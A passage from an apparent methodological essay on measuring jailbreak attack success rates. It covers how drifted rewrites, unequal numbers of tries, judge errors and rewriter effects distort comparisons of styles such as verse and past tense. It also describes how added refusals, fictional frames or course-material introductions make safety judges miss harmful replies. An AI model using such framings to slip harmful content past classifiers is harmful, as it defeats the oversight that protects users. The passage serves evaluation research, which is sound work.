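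| Treatment of the 30 drifted poems | ASR in verse (%) | ASR in prose (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, and count any compliance | 52 | 15 | 37 |
| Keep, and judge against the base prompt | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| Drop from the verse condition only | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Drop from both conditions | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Replace with faithful poems | 31 | 15 | 16 |

Only the last row compares the same 100 requests in prose and verse. Keeping the drifted poems and counting any compliance as a success more than doubles the difference between prose and verse. Judging the drifted poems against the base prompts makes the difference too small, because poems that never asked for a recipe count as failed attacks.

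Dropping the drifted poems from only the verse condition means comparing 70 easier requests in verse with all 100 in prose. Dropping the same requests from both conditions corrects that mismatch, and the 20-point difference is accurate for the remaining 70. It is still a poor estimate for the full set because it leaves out the requests that the target resists most. In another study, the estimate could instead be too low, if verse made more difference to the severe requests than to the mild ones.

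Discarding failed rewrites tends to leave easier requests in the sample when severity affects both the rewriter and the target. A rewriter trained to avoid harm may soften a severe request or refuse to rewrite it, and the target is also more likely to refuse that request. A stricter check can therefore increase the selection bias while removing more drift. In the poetry study, fewer than 12 of 1,200 poems were discarded, which could have changed the ASR by less than a percentage point, so drifted poems that passed the category check are a greater concern.

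One remedy is to rewrite the failures instead of discarding them, which keeps every item in the comparison. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, the model rewrote the 3% that failed until the annotators accepted them. But if a severe request needs twenty attempts, the accepted poem may not be typical of the rewriter's work. A fair comparison would allow a neutral rewrite the same number of attempts.

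If some requests still have no faithful rewrite, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest ASR that the missing cases would allow. In the invented study, faithful versions of the 30 drifted poems might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the ASR for verse would be between 28% and 58%, which is 13 to 43 points higher than for prose.

Jordan made a similar calculation for replies on which the two judges disagreed. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, discarding these replies would have removed 20 to 29% of the trials in each condition. The effect of the persuasion technique could then have been anywhere from −27 to +18 points. Jordan's main analysis therefore kept every trial and counted disagreements as non-compliance.

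### Does an attacker need the same request?

One objection to strict equivalence checks is that they would discard prompts that work in practice, since a real attacker doesn't care about exact equivalence. Someone who wants a cake for a party would accept a recipe for a slightly different cake, and would ask a vaguer question if the answer contained the method.

The objection is sound when the aim is to show that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". One forbidden recipe shows that a target can produce it, however much the prompt drifted. A researcher who wants to know how often a pipeline gives attackers what they want can also tolerate some drift, but should judge the replies against the base prompts, because a reply that answers only the rewritten prompt doesn't help the attacker.

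A claim that verse caused the increase also requires the poems to ask for the same thing as the prose. If the poems are vaguer, the researcher has changed both the style and the request. Judging the replies against the base prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the vagueness itself can sometimes lead the model to give the full recipe. The attack has then succeeded, but an equally vague question in prose might have worked just as well.

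Exact equivalence is too strict a requirement, since almost any rewording changes a connotation. Jordan's classifiers suggest a more practical test, because they asked what a fully cooperative answer would provide. Two prompts are close enough if full answers to both would give the same usable content in the same detail. By this standard, replacing a blunt word with a gentle one is not drift if the answer would stay the same, though the substitution is still a confounder.

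## How do repeated tries and automated judges distort comparisons between pipelines?

Even when a poem makes exactly the same request as the base prompt, the comparison between them can be unfair. The researcher may allow the poems twenty tries and the prose one, or may use a judge that makes different mistakes on replies in verse than on replies in prose. Either choice can create a difference in attack success rate (ASR) when the target resists both kinds of prompt equally well, or hide a real difference.

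### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that a request for a forbidden recipe succeeds with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a 5% chance of success, a request has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. A study that gave each poem 20 tries and each prose prompt one could report a rise from 5% to 64% even if verse made no difference.

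For a list of requests, the gain from extra tries also depends on how evenly the successes are spread across them. In each row of this table, the average chance of success on one try is 5%.

| 100 invented requests | ASR with one try (%) | ASR with any success in 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed 5% of the time | 5 | 64 |
| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5 | 44 |
| Five always succeed, 95 never | 5 | 5 |

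The formula gives the maximum, which applies when every request has the same chance of success. Calculating a one-try rate from a published 20-try rate requires the results of the individual tries.

The spread of success rates across prompts can vary with the pipeline's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how a model picks its words. The one-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR for at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, and a prompt that succeeds occasionally is likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

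### Twenty rewrites in the past tense

The effect of repeated tries can be hard to separate from the effect of a rewrite's style, as a study of tense shows. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made 20 rewrites of each request and counted a success if any of them drew an unsafe reply. According to a GPT-4 judge, GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but for 88% of the requests it complied with at least one past-tense rewrite. Newer models have replaced all of the models tested, but the study's design still illustrates the problem.

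The direct requests seem to have had one try each. If their true success rate against GPT-4o was 1% per try, repeating each one 20 times would have succeeded on at most 18% of them. But one success in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and then 20 tries could have reached 64%. The paper's single-try results are more useful. The first past-tense rewrite succeeded for 57% of the requests, so 56 points of the 87-point rise remain when both sides have one try. The other 31 points came from later tries.

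Those 56 points still can't be attributed to the tense alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the past-tense versions but not the originals, and it also turned commands into questions. "Explain how to bake a layer cake" might become "How did people bake layer cakes?", which a short history could answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed something similar with OpenAI's o1 models, which sometimes gave general information on how to write an article when the original request was for the article itself.

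They also ran a comparison that deals with some of these problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the same requests in the future tense, again with 20 tries, and GPT-4o complied with 61%. The rewriter and the number of tries were the same, so the 27-point difference between past and future is better evidence about tense than the 87-point rise. The future-tense result also shows that much of the rise did not require the past tense. Across the eight models in the main experiment, the average ASR was 4% for direct requests, 42% for the future tense and 72% for the past. The difference between the two tenses ranged from 4 points for R2D2, a model trained to withstand attacks, to 49 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

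The experiment did not include present-tense questions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same 20 tries. If such questions had succeeded as often as the future-tense versions, the past tense would account for about 27 percentage points of the success rate on GPT-4o. If they had succeeded 80% of the time, it would account for 8.

### One output against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger mismatch in an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack, which varies the target's decoding settings, had a reported ASR of 89%. The other, which adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt, had 31%. The earlier researchers generated one output per request for the optimized-string attack. For the decoding attack, they generated 392 outputs per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

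A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Comparing one attack's success rate over 392 tries with another's over a single try therefore doesn't establish which attack is better. The string attack had gone through 500 steps of optimization for each request, so the researchers could have given it 392 tries too, by testing the strings from 392 of those steps instead of only the last.

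The same problem affects comparisons between attacks and no attack. A large evaluation of 17 jailbreaks gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but sent the original prompts only once. The original prompts succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%, while many of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent 160 of the original prompts, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2. At least one try succeeded for 83% of them.

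The 83% isn't a good estimate of how unsafe Llama 2 is, because it comes from a slightly different judge and some of the 160 prompts were not really harmful. But the jailbreaks were tested on those harmless prompts too, and asking again did about as well as elaborate rewriting. Any attack that is counted as successful when at least one try works should therefore be compared with repeated sampling of the original prompt. The eleven-tone study by Panda and Rai probably needed this baseline too, since its styled requests seem to have had eleven tries.

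### Requiring success every time

A stricter counting rule has the opposite bias. In May 2026, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) proposed Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), which counts a prompt as successful only if k verdicts in a row are all harmful:

CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ,

where each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for a safe one. If the verdicts are independent and each is harmful with probability p, the prompt passes with probability p^k. A prompt that works 80% of the time would pass ten verdicts in a row only 11% of the time, although it would almost certainly pass a rule that accepts any success in ten.

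Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open-weight models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking did not change, so the stricter rule affected claims about how often the attacks work more than claims about which works best.

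When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, the fall disappeared, which suggests that the random variation came from the judge, not the target, and that the ten verdicts mostly concerned the same reply. The paper describes CAS as a test of whether a prompt works repeatedly, but that would require a new reply for each verdict. The precision of the results is unclear because the paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another.

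Monteuuis and colleagues also used the rule to choose prompts. The attack keeps searching until it finds a prompt that succeeds k times in a row, and only then adds it to the test set. Raising k from 1 to 10 at this stage increased the later ASR by 12 to 30 points, even when the later test required ten harmful verdicts. The researchers present this as a way to build more dependable attacks, and it makes sense for that purpose.

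Such screening can inflate the success rate of whichever style receives it. For example, a researcher might start with 100 poems, half of which succeed 10% of the time and half 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. If the researcher tries each poem once and keeps those that work, the remaining set will contain, on average, 5 of the weaker poems and 25 of the stronger ones. When retested, these 30 poems will succeed about 43% of the time, although neither the poems nor the target has changed. If the prose prompts weren't screened, selection alone would raise verse's score by 13 points relative to prose. Counting the screening tries would inflate the score further, because every poem the researcher kept had succeeded on that try.

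### How judge errors enter the rate

Everything so far assumes that the judge is right. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and the balance between them affects the ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuinely successful attacks that the judge labels successful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels successful. If α is the true probability of success, Chouldechova and colleagues show that with one try per request

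expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term is the share of replies that are successes the judge catches, and the second is the share that are false alarms. In their example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the expected ASR is 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

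The same formula applies when comparing two prompt styles on one target. A request in verse may get a reply in verse, and a persona may lead the target to answer in character or begin with an apology. If the judge makes more mistakes on such replies, the measured effect of prompt style includes judging errors caused by the form of the reply.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured this reaction directly. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model retell each one as a story. People who labelled the stories without seeing the earlier labels gave the same label in every case, so the retelling had not changed which replies were harmful, but it did change the judges' error rates. The table puts those error rates into the formula for an imaginary attack that truly succeeds 20% of the time in both forms.

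| Judge | Expected ASR, original replies (%) | Expected ASR, replies as stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 35 | 24 |
| WildGuard | 29 | 22 |
| ShieldGemma | 18 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 | 34 |

A style that made the target answer in stories would seem to make the attack 11 points less successful with the HarmBench classifier as judge, and 5 points more successful with Llama Guard 3. The smaller changes are uncertain because each error rate comes from only 50 replies, and the rise for Llama Guard 3 depends on three of them. The HarmBench classifier's fall is more certain, since it missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 in story form.

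### Judges that react to form

Judges can disagree greatly even when no one has changed the form of the replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but 16% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose language models raised fewer false alarms but caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies. These figures imply an ASR of about 45% as judged by people, 53% by the classifier, and 3%, 8% and 36% by the three language models.

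Gao then added harmless text, such as a sentence of refusal, an educational introduction or a fictional frame, around harmful replies that each judge had labelled correctly. At least one addition changed the verdict on 57 to 100% of the replies for the language-model judges, compared with 3.4% for the classifier. Two people checked 80 of the changed cases and concluded that all still contained the harmful content, although the refusal sentence had at first misled one checker twice.

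These results probably exaggerate the weakness of current judges. The three language models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions. The 100% figure comes from only 16 replies, because that model had initially classified so few harmful replies correctly.

A study with a wider range of judges found more localized weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection and placed nine fixed passages before or after them. The replies themselves did not change, so a changed verdict was probably an error. To find out how often a verdict would change by chance, they also showed seven of the eight judges the same input repeatedly, or used a rule-based judge that never varies.

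Most judges' verdicts hardly changed. But when a polite refusal preceded the harmful text, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.5% by chance, and its true positive rate fell from 97% to 78%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.4% in the same test. Llama Guard 4 was more sensitive to an introduction that presented the text as university course material, which changed 12.3% of its verdicts. Another safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%, which is within its random variation.

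The passages with the largest effects change more than the reply's tone. A refusal or a mention of a course adds a claim, and both passages combine several elements. Zhou and colleagues therefore analyzed separately the passages that add only commentary, such as disclaimers and moral reflections. These changed about 2% of verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, and their directional tests were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A style that makes the target hedge a little may barely affect such judges, while a persona that makes it announce a refusal before answering could substantially affect one of them.

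Unusual wording can also make automated judges label harmless replies as harmful. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a model paraphrase replies and checked whether six safety classifiers kept their labels. Among replies that IBM's Granite Guardian 8B had confidently labelled safe, 0.06% had their label changed by at least one ordinary paraphrase. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk, the figure was 18.9%. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from 0.25% to 6.5%. Some of the increase may reflect changes in meaning, because a small language model both wrote and checked the ordinary paraphrases, and styled rewriting leaves more room for such changes. If the effect is real, a harmless refusal in Shakespearean English could be counted as a successful attack and raise the ASR for verse.

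Judges can also change the apparent ranking of attack styles. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, placed 100 harmful requests in nine kinds of attack wrapper and gave the same 900 replies to eight judges. The judges labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the replies as compliance. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 45 successes among the past-tense attacks and 26 among those with a fictional frame. gpt-oss-20b agreed with the reference judge on all of these replies, but Llama-3.3-70B agreed on 40 of the 45 and only 2 of the 26. A researcher using Llama-3.3-70B could conclude that fictional framing hardly works.

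Bin Safi suggests that the judges' instructions contributed. The instructions defined an evasive reply partly as one that retreats into fiction or a general overview without harmful detail, and weaker judges may have reacted to the fiction and ignored the detail. The reference judge is also a model and may have missed some successes. People who labelled a sample of the replies found more compliance than the reference judge did, an estimated 27% overall compared with 17% on the same sample.

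### False alarms add up over many tries

Repeated tries compound judge errors. If a target never complies but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies, the measured ASR is 2% with one try and 33% with 20 tries, assuming independent errors. Errors on replies to the same request will often be correlated, which would reduce the second figure, but a search through thousands of replies still leaves many chances for a false positive.

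Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and can try thousands of versions. They had people check 6,642 replies to several attacks that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The reviewers agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, according to the paper's counts, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

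The title comes from a further test, in which four judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced selection of these replies. That result applies to difficult cases, because the first judge's choice of replies had already removed most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right. This selection affects the Best-of-N finding less, because an attack that stops at the first flagged reply relies on the same kind of verdict that people checked.

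The choice of judge can matter as much as the number of tries. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million replies from a small Qwen model under Best-of-N. One labelled 4.4% of them successful and the other 0.3%, and only 0.12% were labelled successful by both. If every request had the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries would be 59% according to the first judge and 6% according to the second.

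### One model in several roles

Many pipelines use one model for more than one job, as when DeepSeek-R1 served as rewriter, target and judge in the poetry study. The mistakes at each stage may then be related. If a model answers a poem because it fails to detect the harm in it, it may also miss the harm when it judges the answer, which would make the ASR too low. A model that softened a request while rewriting it might also count an answer to the softened version as a successful attack, which would make the ASR too high.

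A judge might also score its own replies more leniently. The evidence for this in safety tests is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) rescored 318 runs, leaving out the judge that had produced each run. Every final verdict that changed went from safe to misaligned, which suggests that models had judged their own runs leniently. But *VirtualCrime* (2026), which had four judges score the same 374 turns of simulated crime, found no favouritism towards models from the judge's own company. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern either, and Owiredu-Ashley had too few conversations to tell.

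A fair test of self-preference must compare judges on the same reply. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give it, so a model isn't counted as biased just for ranking its own good answers highly. The test must also correct for judges that are lenient overall, as *VirtualCrime* did by subtracting each judge's average score. None of these tests covers a judge that also wrote the attack prompts, so the risk from having one model write the prompts, answer them and judge the answers remains largely unmeasured.

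The concern is clearer when the same judge guides the search for a prompt and scores the result. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) used the same language model for both roles in attacks on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For one attack, the ASR was 6% with a Qwen judge and 88% with a Gemma judge. Because the judge affected both which prompts the attack produced and how the replies were scored, we can't tell how much of the 82-point difference came from each. Scoring the final replies with a different judge would at least keep the attack from benefiting twice from the same judge's errors.

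### Equal tries and separate error rates

To avoid unequal counting, studies have to give every condition the same number of tries, including the original prompts and any neutral rewrites, and use the same stopping rule, temperatures and screening. Even when the totals are equal, a condition with twenty rewrites and one reply to each can have an advantage over a condition with one rewrite and twenty replies, because its tries are more varied. Publishing the one-try ASR beside the 20-try ASR lets readers see how much the extra tries added.

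For the judge, people need to label a sample of replies from each condition, without knowing the judge's verdict. The sample has to include replies that the judge called safe. Schwinn and colleagues checked only replies that their judge had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not missed successes. With both error rates, a researcher can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the true success rate for one try:

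α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge reports an ASR of 18% for prose and 31% for verse. On prose, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.10, so the true rate is 10%. On verse, it misses more successes and raises fewer false alarms, with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05, so the true rate is 40%. The true difference is therefore 30 points, compared with the reported 13. Correcting both reported rates with the prose error rates would give a difference of only 16 points.

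Gao recommends a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has a precision of 90% when half the attacks succeed, but 32% when one in twenty does. A precision measured on poems that often succeed will therefore not be accurate for prose prompts that mostly fail.

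Labelling enough replies takes a lot of work. With 50 truly harmful replies from a condition, an estimated TPR of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which makes the corrected ASR uncertain too. Better instructions for the judge can reduce the errors with little effort. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, the effect of the added refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. But Bin Safi also told judges to consider substance and not form, and several of them still missed nearly all the successes in fictional replies. Adding more judges doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

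## How can the effect of a style be separated from the effect of a rewriter?

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they come from the same number of tries and an accurate judge, but that doesn't show why they differ. To attribute the difference to style, a researcher needs a comparison in which only the style changes.

### The two prompts to compare

The comparison is between two versions of one request by the same rewriter, one in verse and one in plain prose. Let Y(verse, w) be 1 if the attack succeeds when rewriter w turns the request into verse and 0 if it fails, and let Y(plain, w) be the same for the prose version. Then

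style effect for w = average over all requests of [Y(verse, w) − Y(plain, w)].

The experimenter keeps the request, target, judge, filters, wrapper text and number of tries fixed, along with the rewriter's sampling settings and every part of the meta-prompt that doesn't concern style.

Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. In medicine it is hard to measure because a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. A jailbreak researcher can send the target two versions of the same request, but has trouble producing versions that differ only in style.

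What counts as the style depends on the instruction. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem for reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. They use a language model to add or remove an attribute of a reply, such as helpfulness, and measure how the score changes. They point out that telling the model to make a reply more helpful is a different intervention from telling it to do so by adding relevant information, though both are called "helpfulness". Likewise, "write a poem" and "write a rhyming poem full of metaphors" define different styles, so a style effect is always specific to the instruction used.

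Reber and colleagues also separate the effect of adding an attribute to texts that lack it from the effect of removing it from texts that have it. Most jailbreak studies start with prose benchmarks, so they measure the effect of adding verse to requests that people wrote in prose. Removing verse from requests that people chose to write as poems could give a different result.

### Original prose against verse

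In a hypothetical study, a target model complies with 8% of the original prose prompts and 45% of the poems that rewriter A makes from them. Because each poem is paired with its original, a different mix of requests can't explain the 37-point difference, provided the poems still ask for the same things. The difference measures how much the whole rewriting pipeline increases compliance, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of style, because the writer, length and vocabulary change too.

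The original prompts also have their own styles. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 requests from seven jailbreak benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each to its harmful intent, using only words from the request. "Create a list of steps to bake a layer cake" would become "Bake a layer cake." They checked the results with an entailment model and read 100 of them. They sent both versions to 36 models, and 32 complied more often with the full request than with the bare intent.

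A study that compares benchmark prompts with poems may therefore be comparing two styles. If the original asks for a list and the poem doesn't, the rewrite adds the effect of verse but also removes the effect of asking for a list. The 37-point difference could then underestimate the effect of adding verse to a bare request.

GPT-4o was also a rewriter here, though. It turned some questions into fragments, and it dropped the demand for detailed instructions and a condition about equipment from one request about a dangerous chemical. A target model may answer a fragment with a definition because the fragment doesn't make clear what the user wants. Some of the gap between the two versions may therefore come from lost clarity or content rather than style.

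A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of this problem. Xiao and colleagues prepared 50 intents by hand and combined each with six fixed phrases, each specifying a form for the answer. Asking for Shakespearean English raised the average ASR by 28.7 points, a news story by 13.4, a poem by 10.2, a legal document by 5.1, code by 3.5 and a list by 1.5. The wording of the intent stayed the same, so a rewriting model's tendencies can't explain the differences.

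These phrases ask for a reply in verse, whereas adversarial poetry puts the request itself in verse, so the 10.2-point figure can't be used to correct the poetry study's result. The Shakespearean figure may also include judge errors, since Pinneri and Louizos found that some safety classifiers change their verdicts when a reply imitates Shakespeare. The request for a poem raised the ASR for only 19 of the 36 models, so the average poorly predicts the effect on any single model.

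Xiao and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results for the bare intents and for the same intents in several styles. That would give every style a common baseline, but styles that can't be produced by adding a fixed phrase would still need a rewriter.

### A neutral rewrite from the same rewriter

To separate the two effects, the researcher has the rewriter produce a plain version of each request as well as a poem. Suppose rewriter A's poems succeed 45% of the time and its plain versions 10%. The style effect is then 45 − 10 = 35 points, and the other 2 points of the 37-point gap between the poems and the original requests are the rewriter effect. The style effect therefore excludes anything A does to every prompt, such as fixing grammar or replacing blunt verbs.

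The two meta-prompts should match except in the style they ask for. A neutral version of Sorokoletova and colleagues' template would keep the instructions to mask the request and ask for practical guidance. It would ask for prose instead of a poem, and its examples would be prose passages that set a scene and end in an instruction. A researcher who also removed the masking instruction would wrongly attribute the effect of masking to verse.

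A neutral rewrite is hard to specify. A rewriter told to change nothing may return the original text, and the control then includes none of the changes the rewriter tends to make. One told to simplify the request may remove context that the poem keeps. It is better to tell the rewriter to use plain prose and new words, with as much freedom to rearrange the request as it has when writing the poem. Plain prose is still a style, so the comparison measures the effect of verse relative to that kind of prose.

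Rewriters can also answer a prompt instead of rewriting it. GPT-4o often did this when Reber and colleagues gave it texts phrased as questions, until they instructed it not to. Jailbreak studies are especially vulnerable to this error because nearly all their base prompts are questions or instructions. If it happens more often with prose than with verse, the neutral set will contain more unusable prompts than the verse set.

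Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison of the past and future tenses has the same structure, with a second style in place of the neutral rewrite.

A neutral rewrite doesn't control for changes that the rewriter makes only when it writes verse. Rewriter A might add an apprentice and a village fair to its poems but never to its prose. Any effect of these additions then counts as part of the style effect, although a poem doesn't need them.

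### Matching length and vocabulary

If a researcher suspects that a particular side effect of rewriting influences the results, they can build the same side effect into the neutral version. To control for length, the same rewriter can write a prose version with the same scene and about as many words as the poem. The content of the extra words matters, because repeating the request may affect the target differently from adding a paragraph about a village fair.

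Evidence suggests that length alone has a small effect. In the benchmark requests that Xiao and colleagues studied, the length of the wording around an intent had a correlation of 0.129 with the increase in ASR, so it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in that increase. But that wording was usually a short phrase, and the result may not hold for a poem three times as long as its original.

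Vocabulary probably matters more than verse form. A researcher can test this by making four versions of each request, in prose and in verse, with and without explicit words. These invented results for rewriter A show what comparing the four versions could reveal.

| Form | Blunt words (%) | Gentle words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 10 | 30 |
| Verse | 16 | 45 |

The neutral rewrites are in the blunt prose cell and the ordinary poems are in the gentle verse cell. The two cells differ by 35 points. Changing to gentle words first adds 20 points, and then changing to verse adds 15. In the opposite order, verse adds only 6 points and gentle words add 29. Each change has a larger effect when the other is already present, so there is no single correct way to divide the 35 points between them.

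Sorokoletova and colleagues swapped vocabulary between poems and prose but didn't report success rates for all four combinations. Their results therefore show that vocabulary matters, but not how much of the increase it explains.

A prose control can also match the poem too closely. If it has the poem's length, scene, metaphors and unusual word order, very little of the style is left to test. A small difference between the poem's results and the control's would then show that line breaks and rhyme add little, but it wouldn't show that poetry has no effect.

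### Crossing styles with rewriters

The results so far all come from rewriter A. In a crossed design, every rewriter puts every request into every style, so a researcher can see whether the style effect depends on the rewriter. The invented study now adds rewriter B, with the same requests, target and judge. The requests in their original prose still succeed 8% of the time.

| Rewriter | Neutral (%) | Verse (%) | Verse minus original (points) | Verse minus neutral (points) |
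|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 45 | 37 | 35 |
| B | 20 | 31 | 23 | 11 |

A study that compared only the originals and the poems would report increases of 37 points for rewriter A and 23 for rewriter B. Measured against the neutral rewrites, the style effects are 35 and 11 points. The first comparison makes the rewriters look more alike than they are because it attributes to verse the 12 points that B adds to any prompt it rewrites.

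A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the other. The main effect of verse is the average of its effects under the two rewriters, 35 and 11 points, which is 23 points. This equals B's naive increase only by coincidence. Averaged across the two styles, A's prompts succeed 27.5% of the time and B's succeed 25.5%, so the main effect of the rewriter is 2 points.

Reporting only these main effects, a 23-point gain from verse and almost no effect from the choice of rewriter, would be badly misleading, even though the arithmetic is right. The rewriter seems not to matter because B's neutral prompts do 10 points better than A's while A's poems do 14 points better than B's, and these differences nearly cancel in the average.

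An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on the other. Here it is 35 − 11 = 24 points, slightly more than the 23-point main effect of verse. That main effect is an average, and neither rewriter produced an effect close to it. Rewriter A might write obscure poems that hide the request while B writes clear ones, or B might soften the words of every prompt, which leaves verse with less to add. The researcher would have to read the prompts or match their vocabulary to choose between these explanations.

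An interaction can appear on one scale but not on another. Suppose verse raises one rewriter's ASR from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 60%. The gains are 10 and 20 points, but verse multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 in both cases, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. A and B differ on the odds scale too, since verse multiplies the odds by 7.4 for A and by 1.8 for B.

Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a simple difference. With 200 requests and one try per version, the margin of error on the 24 points is about 12 points either way if the results are independent. With 50 requests it is about 23 points, and chance could just about explain the disagreement. Using the same requests in every version usually narrows these margins, because a request that succeeds in one version tends to succeed in others.

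Panda and Rai came close to this design when they used both templates and GPT-4.1 to put the same requests into eleven tones. But they did not have a neutral version from each rewriter, so their results show that the rewriters differ but not how much the tones add to each rewriter's own effect. Two rewriters would also be too few to show what a typical rewriter does.

### Human versions of the same requests

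Language models may share habits because they are trained on similar text and in similar ways. If every model softens explicit words when it writes verse, the softening will look like an effect of verse in a crossed design that uses only models. Researchers can check for this by having people write both a poem and a plain version of each request, and treating each writer as another rewriter in the analysis.

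The human writers should work on the same requests as the models. Bisconti and colleagues did not do this with their twenty poems. The writers also shouldn't see the target's replies while they write.

Reber and colleagues cite a benchmark from outside safety research in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the ambiance, so that researchers could measure how that change affected a model's rating of the whole review. Turning a technical request into a poem without losing anything is harder, and poets differ in skill. If rewrites by people and models produced similar style effects, that would be good evidence that model habits don't explain the effects. Different effects could come from either those habits or the particular people.

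### Rewriting into verse and back

A researcher can have the rewriter turn its own poem back into prose instead of using a separate neutral version. This method, introduced by Reber and colleagues as RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts contain the rewriter's incidental changes.

Let R(y) be the score that a reward model gives text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be versions of y rewritten to have or lack an attribute. For a text that lacks the attribute, the estimated effect is

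R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

For a text that already has it, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

Neither formula uses the original text's score. RATE averages the results within each group, then weights each average by the number of texts in that group.

The method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For instance, GPT-4o may fix typos, but it must be equally likely to do so when adding the attribute as when removing it. The second is that those changes shift the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. The unwanted changes then have the same expected effect on both sides of the comparison, so subtraction cancels it. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient and that they proved the result to show that the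 approach can work at all.

The researchers tested RATE, which compares two rewrites, by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be almost zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o made it start with a consonant and also corrected its typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from single rewrites became steadily less accurate.

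Applying RATE to jailbreak prompts is an extension of the method. The rewriter would turn each prose request into a poem and then, without seeing the original, turn the poem back into prose. The estimate is

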